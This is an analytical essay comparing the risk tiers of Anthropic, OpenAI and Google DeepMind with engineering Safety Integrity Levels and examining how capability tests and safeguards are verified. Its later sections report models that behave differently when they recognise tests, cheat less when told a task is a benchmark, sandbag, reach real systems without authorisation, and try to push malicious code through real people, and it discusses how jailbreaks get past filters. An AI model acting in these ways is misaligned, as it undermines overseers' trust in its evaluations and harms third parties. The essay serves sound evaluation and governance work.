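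The numbers didn't always match after the change. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would cross the "AI R&D-4" threshold. That threshold required the ASL-3 security standard and an argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Developers also refer to the research organisation RAND's separate security levels for protecting model weights, where SL4 is one of the higher levels. A "4" could therefore describe a model's ability to do research, a set of company safeguards, or a degree of protection against theft.

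In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to automating research but still poor at chemistry, so a single level for all its abilities would be misleading.

Two months later Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it had not established that it had. Anyone who called Opus 4 "an ASL-3 model" with the 2023 definition in mind would have misunderstood what Anthropic had found.

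In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the meaning again, and it now uses ASLs only for the safeguards it maintains on existing models. It found lists of controls too rigid for describing what future models will need, so it no longer plans an ASL-4 that a future model would trigger. ASL-3 is still the name for current protections, which include access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and filters at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers".

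OpenAI's labels changed in a different way. In the first draft of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) scored each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after them. OpenAI could release a model only if no score after safeguards was above medium, and could continue developing it only if none was above high. Safeguards could therefore lower a model's score without changing its abilities, and "high" was ambiguous unless the speaker specified which score it was.

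In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades, which had played no practical part in its work, and defined High and Critical by capability. Anthropic's label thus went from describing models to describing safeguards, while OpenAI's went from describing risk to describing capability. A higher label is now reassuring at Anthropic, because a model at ASL-3 has better protection than one at ASL-2, but worrying at OpenAI, because an unprotected Critical model could do more damage than an unprotected High one.

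GPT-6 Astra shows how OpenAI's newer labels work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, but it still describes Astra as Critical. Under the 2023 draft, Astra would have needed a second score of medium or lower before release.

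The label also didn't determine what the protections should be. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and committed to halting further development of any such model until it had. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came near the threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs.

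OpenAI also organises this work in other ways. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal requirements in California and the European Union, has "risk tiers" for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should define such tiers by model capability, but may add model tendencies or estimates of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by stage, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release.

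### Comparing tiers with SILs

The developers don't present their tiers as a kind of SIL. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions.

| | SIL | Capability threshold | ASL since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A protective function, such as a reactor shutdown | A model, and sometimes how people use it | The safeguards on existing models |
| What a higher label means | The function must fail less often | The model could do more harm if unprotected | The safeguards are stronger |
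| Effect of other protections | They can lower the required SIL | They normally leave the classification unchanged | They are what the label describes |
| Failure rate | A range for each level | Usually none | None |
| What follows from it | A reliability target and a set of development methods | Safeguards, or an argument that the risk is acceptable | A commitment to keep the safeguards or improve them |

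In the reactor example, the closest equivalent to a capability threshold is the statement that, without protection, high pressure in the reactor will cause an explosion. A chemist could establish this without knowing anything about the shutdown system. The SIL comes only at the end of the risk assessment.

Some capability thresholds contain numbers, but the numbers measure speed or cost. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year. Its highest research threshold was two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The 2026 policy has a similar test with a different example, in which normal progress is a 9-fold increase in a year and doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase. These figures help people decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but they don't give the chance that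 the model will cause a catastrophe.

A closer counterpart to a SIL would be a failure target for the safeguards. Suppose that a model attracts 50 serious requests a year for help with a weapon, and that 1 in 100 of the people who got such help would go on to cause a catastrophe. Without safeguards, this would mean 0.5 catastrophes a year. If the public tolerated one in 10,000 years, the safeguards could fail on at most this proportion of requests:

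0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

All of these figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently on each request, but attackers can easily reuse a method that works. A filter is therefore more like software with a hidden fault than a relay that occasionally sticks. If someone publishes a way past the filters and it works for a week before the developer blocks it, about 1 in 52 of the year's requests will succeed, even if attackers send no more requests that week than usual. That is almost a hundred times the target.

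Under OpenAI's framework, staff choose how to measure the effectiveness of each safeguard in a given release and set a minimum score, but the framework has no general standard for those scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the passages on safeguards generally have no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

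Developers who state no failure rate avoid one of the main faults of SILs, which is that engineers usually can't verify the stated rate for software. But an outsider who knows a model has ASL-3 safeguards still can't tell how often those safeguards fail.

### Are capability, safeguards and remaining risk still confused?

A single tier can easily stand for three different things: how dangerous a model is without protection, how good its protection is, and how much danger is left. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, identifies six measurement problems in such frameworks and recommends ways to make them more valid and reliable. A measure is valid if it captures what people want to know, and reliable if repeated measurements agree. Her article appeared in autumn 2024, when Anthropic's 2023 definition was still in force or had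 only just changed. That definition had a validity problem, because a number that covers both a model and its protections doesn't measure either one separately.

The newer frameworks are better in this respect. Google DeepMind assesses a model's "inherent risk" before safeguards and its "residual risk" after them, then decides separately whether the residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI's two reports make a similar division. Anthropic commits to analysing the absolute risk left after its safeguards for each type of threat, and to explaining whether the benefits justify it.

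Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims about abilities, tendencies and safeguards in its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So for this danger, Anthropic relies more on the models not being misaligned than on its ability to contain them if they are, which a reader couldn't learn from an ASL.

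The disadvantage is that nobody can combine words as engineers combine failure rates. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that the model is misaligned, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance that the safeguards would contain it if it were. That leaves a 0.25% chance of a misaligned model that the safeguards fail to contain. Another reader might take the same words to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%. The second result is nine times the first, and a whole SIL spans a factor of ten. When Anthropic (2026) announced these reports in February, it said that they would quantify risk, but the August report states its main claims in words.

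Some capability thresholds are also partly estimates of risk, although they are supposed to be separate from it. A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. To estimate it, staff need to know how many people would try to build a weapon, how many of them would succeed without the model, and how public health agencies would respond. A change in any of these could move the same model across the threshold.

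Thresholds for automated research have a similar problem. One of Google DeepMind's requires that people have already used the model to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. Whether a model meets it therefore depends on what has already happened as well as on the model itself. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is met either if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

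In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't count under the second route, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to a quarter of its normal rate, but AI models working as researchers make it four times faster. Progress then continues at its normal rate, and the models don't cross the threshold by this route. With plentiful chips, the same models would have made progress four times faster than normal and crossed it. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress isn't a sign of that. But the result depends on conditions such as chip supply as well as on what the models can do.

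Remaining risk is also ambiguous, because it can mean the total danger from a model or the danger it adds to a world that already has similar models. Google DeepMind may consider a release acceptable partly because another company's model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and it remains more protective than that developer. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

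SILs have no such adjustment. A chemical company can't justify a lower level for its shutdown system by pointing out that the plant next door has none. The AI developers' version makes some sense, since an attacker refused by one model can go to another, whereas an unsafe plant adds risk even if the one next door is also unsafe. But it means that two models with the same abilities, safeguards and absolute risk can receive different decisions because they were released in different months.

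### A model or a system in use?

Safety engineers have a more basic objection to grading models. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and emerges from how its parts interact. Examining one valve can't show whether a plant is safe, and calling the valve safe is meaningless without knowing what it is connected to. Redmill made a similar complaint about the "SIL 3 pump".

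In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the argument about AI. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer's request from a criminal's. Email providers and web browsers have more of the relevant context, such as where a link leads, so they are often better placed to stop the attack.

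On this view, a capability threshold at most identifies a component that could be dangerous. Whether it is dangerous depends on who can use it, which tools it can operate, who monitors it and what other defences exist. A model that can find software flaws is useful to a hospital's security team but dangerous to the hospital if extortionists use it, and its tier is the same in both cases.

The developers still have a good reason to start with the model. Engineers can study the one plant where a shutdown system does its job, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the systems that customers will build with it. The original safeguards may not last either. Google DeepMind points out that someone who releases or modifies the weights without permission may be able to remove every safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it.

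For this reason, developers try to measure what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, using the best available supporting software, but treats the result as a lower bound on what others may later achieve. For a similar reason, MISRA had engineers rate the loss of control rather than the eventual crash.

This reply works well for deciding how carefully to guard the weights, but less well for deciding whether a particular product is safe enough. The developers' rules already take account of this. OpenAI requires a new assessment if a change in how it offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the old assessment inapplicable. Its rules also cover agents, which combine a model with tools so that it can carry out tasks, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. Since October 2024, Anthropic has allowed different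 safeguards for the general public and for sufficiently trusted users.

Which safeguards matter can also depend on the route to harm, so a model's abilities alone may not be enough to choose them. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons threat at that level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals and filters, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. For automated research, the main concern was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

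Google DeepMind makes the engineers' point about its own research threshold. It expects faster AI development to come from systems of models integrated into people's workflows rather than from a model alone. Stolen weights would therefore be less useful, which the company counts as a reason against the most expensive security.

Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of its thresholds, because such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. This holds only if the tests covered the systems that people will build with the model. The company tries to ensure this by giving models extra tools and computing power during testing. But a customer could later connect the model to laboratory equipment or to a second model with different strengths, and the combination might be able to do things that neither part could do in testing.

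Anthropic lists its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and this threshold depends on both. A system crosses it only if people rely on the system heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. A company could therefore cross the threshold without training a new model, for example by letting an existing one edit the code that trains its successor.

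## Can tests show that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards suffice?

A developer can justify releasing a model by arguing either that it lacks a dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but the safeguards will keep people from misusing it. Tests can easily disprove both claims. If a model guides a novice through making a dangerous virus, it has the ability. If a tester gets the same instructions past the filters, the filters have failed. Proving either claim is much harder, because it means showing that something won't happen, and testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

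### From a low score to a missing ability

Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of biology questions correctly, and its developer concludes that it couldn't significantly help anyone make a weapon. The developer is assuming that the testers got the model's best performance, that the model didn't deliberately underperform, that the questions are a good proxy for the work of making a weapon, and that nobody can improve the model much after the test.

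Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, can change a result a lot. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and keeps the best answer, a technique called best-of-N, the model will succeed 65% of the time, though a real user would also have to recognise the right answer. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps.

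Testers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and usually easier. If a model fails an easy proxy, that helps rule out the danger. For example, a model that can't explain how to grow ordinary cells presumably can't guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Once models do well on the easy proxies, those tests can no longer rule out the danger, but they don't show that the models are dangerous either, because they leave out much of what makes the real task hard.

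A model can also become more useful after the test without any change to its weights. Customers connect it to tools, give it more computing time for each answer, or find better ways to prompt it. Kasirzadeh lists such improvements among the reasons evaluating a model's potential for catastrophe is complex.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with some of this uncertainty by requiring a margin. A model that passed the tests was supposed to need at least a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold. Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase, so some margin should have remained at the next test. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated, a sixfold increase takes about six months.

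The margin was also meant to protect against weak elicitation. A comment under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the 2024 changes, quotes the old rule for a model that proved more capable than the tests had suggested. Under that rule, Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that, because of the margin, it would usually not need to withdraw the model altogether.

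In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large it should be. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered this a minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The new policy required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results.

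Two weeks earlier, Kasirzadeh had argued for a larger buffer at the higher levels because the tests were unreliable. This was reasonable, since engineers often add a margin when they can't measure something well. But a margin in effective compute is only useful if testers can tell roughly how far a model is from the threshold, and Anthropic's staff couldn't do this with confidence. The sixfold buffer had the same fault as a SIL's failure rate for software: it was a precise number that nobody could check. Removing it made the policy more honest but left outsiders with less to hold the company to.

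OpenAI's treatment of its test results as lower bounds and Google DeepMind's early alert thresholds are similar allowances for imperfect tests.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with proxy tasks by having people do real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help novices, not how well such classifiers worked.

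Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They had to work out the protocols themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

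The main outcome was finishing all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

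The main result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much help counts as significant. Anthropic's weapons threshold refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but gives no number for how much help that is. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect on this kind of task, for users like these with the models of that time, but it can't distinguish no effect from a doubling.

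Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

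AI helped novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought it close to or above that of human experts. This study and the laboratory study differ too much for a comparison of their results to show how far computer tests exaggerate the danger. Still, a developer who had seen only the computer results would probably have been more worried than one who had also seen the laboratory results. Proxy tasks can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as less.

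### Neither low nor high

Anthropic had to decide on this kind of evidence in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks related to weapons. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Because Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and kept testing. It said it might return to the lower standard if the model turned out not to need these safeguards. It also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

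The extra time didn't settle the question. According to Holden Karnofsky, in February 2026, about nine months after the decision, Anthropic still had neither a good case that the risk was low nor compelling evidence that it was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 version, calls this the "grey zone".

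Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross. The line was supposed to come early enough for companies to stop before they imposed much risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He now expects a long period in which neither side can prove its case. He fears that a company that paused alone during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm while its competitors carried on.

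That argument is about what a unilateral pause would achieve, and it doesn't make the risk acceptable. Someone who thinks developers have the burden of proof could accept everything Karnofsky says about the evidence and still conclude that nobody should release a model in the grey zone.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold for automated research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

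Incentives can influence subjective assessments, and in the grey zone the evidence does little to counteract that pressure. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow its work. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Khastgir and colleagues noted that car makers are under similar pressure to arrive at lower safety levels.

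### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pressure sensor, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can often detect from the prompt or setting that it is probably in a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. Situational awareness includes recognising tests.

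A model can notice a test without acting differently, so Anthropic tried to separate the two with tools that read a model's internal activity. cheema reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's scoring linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

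In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, testing Fable 5.2 in an obvious test environment could underestimate its cheating by a factor of almost five.

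Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. OpenAI has begun to track this gap, which is an admission that its test results may not carry over to real use.

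So developers have to measure how each model's behavior differs between tests and use, and the difference may change with the next model. They can't simply add a margin on the assumption that models behave worse in use.

These experiments test how models choose to behave. A test of ability would give a wrong result if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and models have become better at recognising tests since.

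Test awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software through real people who had nothing to do with the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

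Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test. Only better training would be a reason to expect the same behaviour outside a test.

### A thousand blocked requests

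Safeguards seem easier to test than abilities, since testers can send a filter as many dangerous requests as they like. Suppose they send 1,000 independent requests and the filter blocks them all. If it lets through a fraction p of such requests, its chance of blocking all 1,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

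p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

This uses the same reasoning as the formula for testing a shutdown function, but with a lower confidence level. To support the invented target of 1 failure in 5,000 requests, testers would need about 15,000 blocked requests in a row. A computer can send that many in a day, so test length isn't the obstacle it is for SIL 4.

But the requests have to be independent. If the testers wrote 20 requests and reworded each one 50 times, they may learn little more from the 1,000 results than they would from 20. With 20 independent trials, the upper bound is 14%.

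The test requests also have to resemble the ones the filter will receive in use, and an attacker can make sure that they don't. If 1 in 100,000 possible phrasings of a request gets past the filter, testers who try 1,000 at random have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. They would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of random phrasings get through. But an attacker can keep trying phrasings until one works and then use it to get every later request past the filter.

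In an ordinary plant, the operational profile doesn't depend on where the software's faults are. The pressure in a reactor, for example, is no more likely to reach a particular reading because the program mishandles it. Attackers, however, look for inputs that cause failures, so a failure rate measured on other inputs is little help in predicting how the model will handle theirs. Kasirzadeh raises a similar problem with red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Their skill and creativity may not match those of real attackers, and the inputs they try may differ substantially from those the model will receive in use.

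Measuring how much effort an attack takes is more useful. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports how long AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still not long for someone planning a weapon, and AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

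Even a red-team exercise that finds nothing leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose expert testers spend 2,000 hours on a filter without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant average rate, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 670 hours. But once the model is public, thousands of people may spend a total of 10,000 hours trying. If they are as skilled as the testers, a rate just under that limit would lead them to find about 15 universal jailbreaks on average.

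Anthropic's report says that a reward programme and other testing of its ASL-3 filters had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had identified fixes. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the accompanying announcement, says that Anthropic expected people to discover more. The company planned to strengthen its filters against each one within days or weeks, depending on how serious it was.

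This plan is more reasonable than it looks from the share of blocked requests alone. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the danger came from help with long processes that require repeated exchanges with the model. An attacker whose method stops working after a week may not have learned enough to finish a weapon. The developer then has to show that it detects and repairs breaches quickly, which is different from showing a low failure rate per request. The plan also depends on attackers not finding a new method every week.

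### Acting without an answer

Developers don't always have to resolve the uncertainty about a model's abilities. Anthropic could treat Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold without knowing whether it had. If the model was in fact harmless, the downside was that the safeguards used some extra computing and the filters wrongly blocked some legitimate requests. Engineers make a similar choice when they round a borderline function up to the next SIL.

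Anthropic also took a precaution with its research threshold. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. The promise meant that the decision to examine the risk no longer depended on an uncertain judgment about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

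Precaution works well when the stricter safeguards are ready and not too burdensome, which they weren't for the next thresholds. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or taking a step with a similar effect. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous as a precaution also still has to show that its safeguards work, even though it no longer has to prove that the model is weak.

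More evidence can narrow the uncertainty. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, three to four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a good chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% completion rate in their internet group. Such a trial would be expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it. The results would still arrive late. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, but they did not publish it until the following February, and developers released two new models during the trial.

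AI developers also have a great many records of real use that can serve as evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

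Short had no records this complete for railway signals. But dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. Records are less informative about weapons, because if a user gets dangerous help and the filters don't detect it, the developer may have no incident to count until somebody uses the weapon.

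A good outside reviewer can spot weak elicitation or conclusions that don't follow from the developer's evidence, but can't supply evidence that nobody has collected. Anthropic requires an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed its automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should know how tests can mislead. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed part of one report.

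### Too few trials or the wrong ones

AI developers have a version of the SIL verification problem, with a different cause. For a SIL, engineers know what to measure but usually can't run the system for long enough. If a system ran for 53 years under realistic conditions, with no changes and no dangerous failure, that would be good evidence for SIL 1. AI developers can run thousands of trials overnight, but however many they run, biology questions won't show what a novice could do in a laboratory, and random requests won't show what a determined attacker could find.

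Statistical testing works well for AI when neither users nor the model adapt to the test. For example, a developer can sample ordinary conversations and measure quite accurately how often its filters block legitimate requests. Sampling is less reliable when attackers search for weaknesses or the model responds to being tested. A larger sample then mostly gives a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in the test, not of how it would behave under attack or in real use.

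AI developers also have less time to gather evidence about any one product. Railways can run the same signalling design for decades, so they may eventually answer questions that were open when the design entered service. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when Karnofsky wrote that the risk from Opus 4's generation of models was still unresolved.

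## Would two companies put the same model in the same tier?

Two companies may test the same model, agree exactly on what it can do, and still put it in different tiers, because each company writes its own tier definitions. Similarly, the same car brake gets different safety levels under different engineering standards.

Biological weapons are the easiest area to compare, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds, and Google DeepMind has a critical level and a lower "tracked" level.

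| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model does for them | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly helps them make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | No stated baseline | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to release | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | At least ASL-3 protections, covering more uses |
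| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Gives "meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | No stated baseline | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
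| Google DeepMind, tracked | People with low to medium resources | Creates a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Google DeepMind, critical | People with low to medium resources | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Stronger security, safeguards, and a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

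The companies also differ on how bad the harm has to be. For novel weapons, Anthropic sets the bar at events at least comparable to COVID-19. OpenAI counts harm as severe once it reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but gives no number for either.

### One model, three results

Consider an invented model with these abilities, which all three companies have measured and agree on:

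- When people with an undergraduate biology degree try to make a known dangerous virus, 2% succeed with the tools of 2021, 5% with the AI models already on the market, and 6% with this model.
- If someone connects the model to an automated laboratory, it can make a regulated virus from start to finish without human help.
- The model can't design a new pathogen. A well-funded team that wants one still has to recruit a leading specialist.

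OpenAI would have to classify this model as Critical, because its definition of Critical includes making a regulated biological threat without human intervention, even if the threat is not new. OpenAI would then have to stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic could not put the model over its higher threshold, because the virus is known and the team still needs its specialist. At most, the model would cross the threshold for known weapons, and Anthropic would have to keep its current ASL-3 protections. So one company would have to halt development while the other could continue, only because their thresholds are worded differently.

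For Google DeepMind, the result depends on how much expected harm the model adds. Leaving aside the automated laboratory, suppose 50 people with biology degrees try to make the virus over ten years. One would succeed with the tools of 2021 and three with the model, so the model adds two attacks. If each attack kills 20 people, the model adds 40 expected deaths, which sounds like the tracked level. If each attack kills 5,000, the model adds 10,000, which sounds like the critical level.

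Without the automated laboratory, OpenAI's decision would also depend on judgement. The model triples the success rate compared with 2021, but 94% of people still fail. One assessor could call that meaningful help, and another could say that the model doesn't really enable novices to make the virus.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons doesn't specify a baseline, so its assessors would have to choose one first. The model triples the success rate compared with the tools of 2021, but raises it by only a fifth compared with AI models already on the market.

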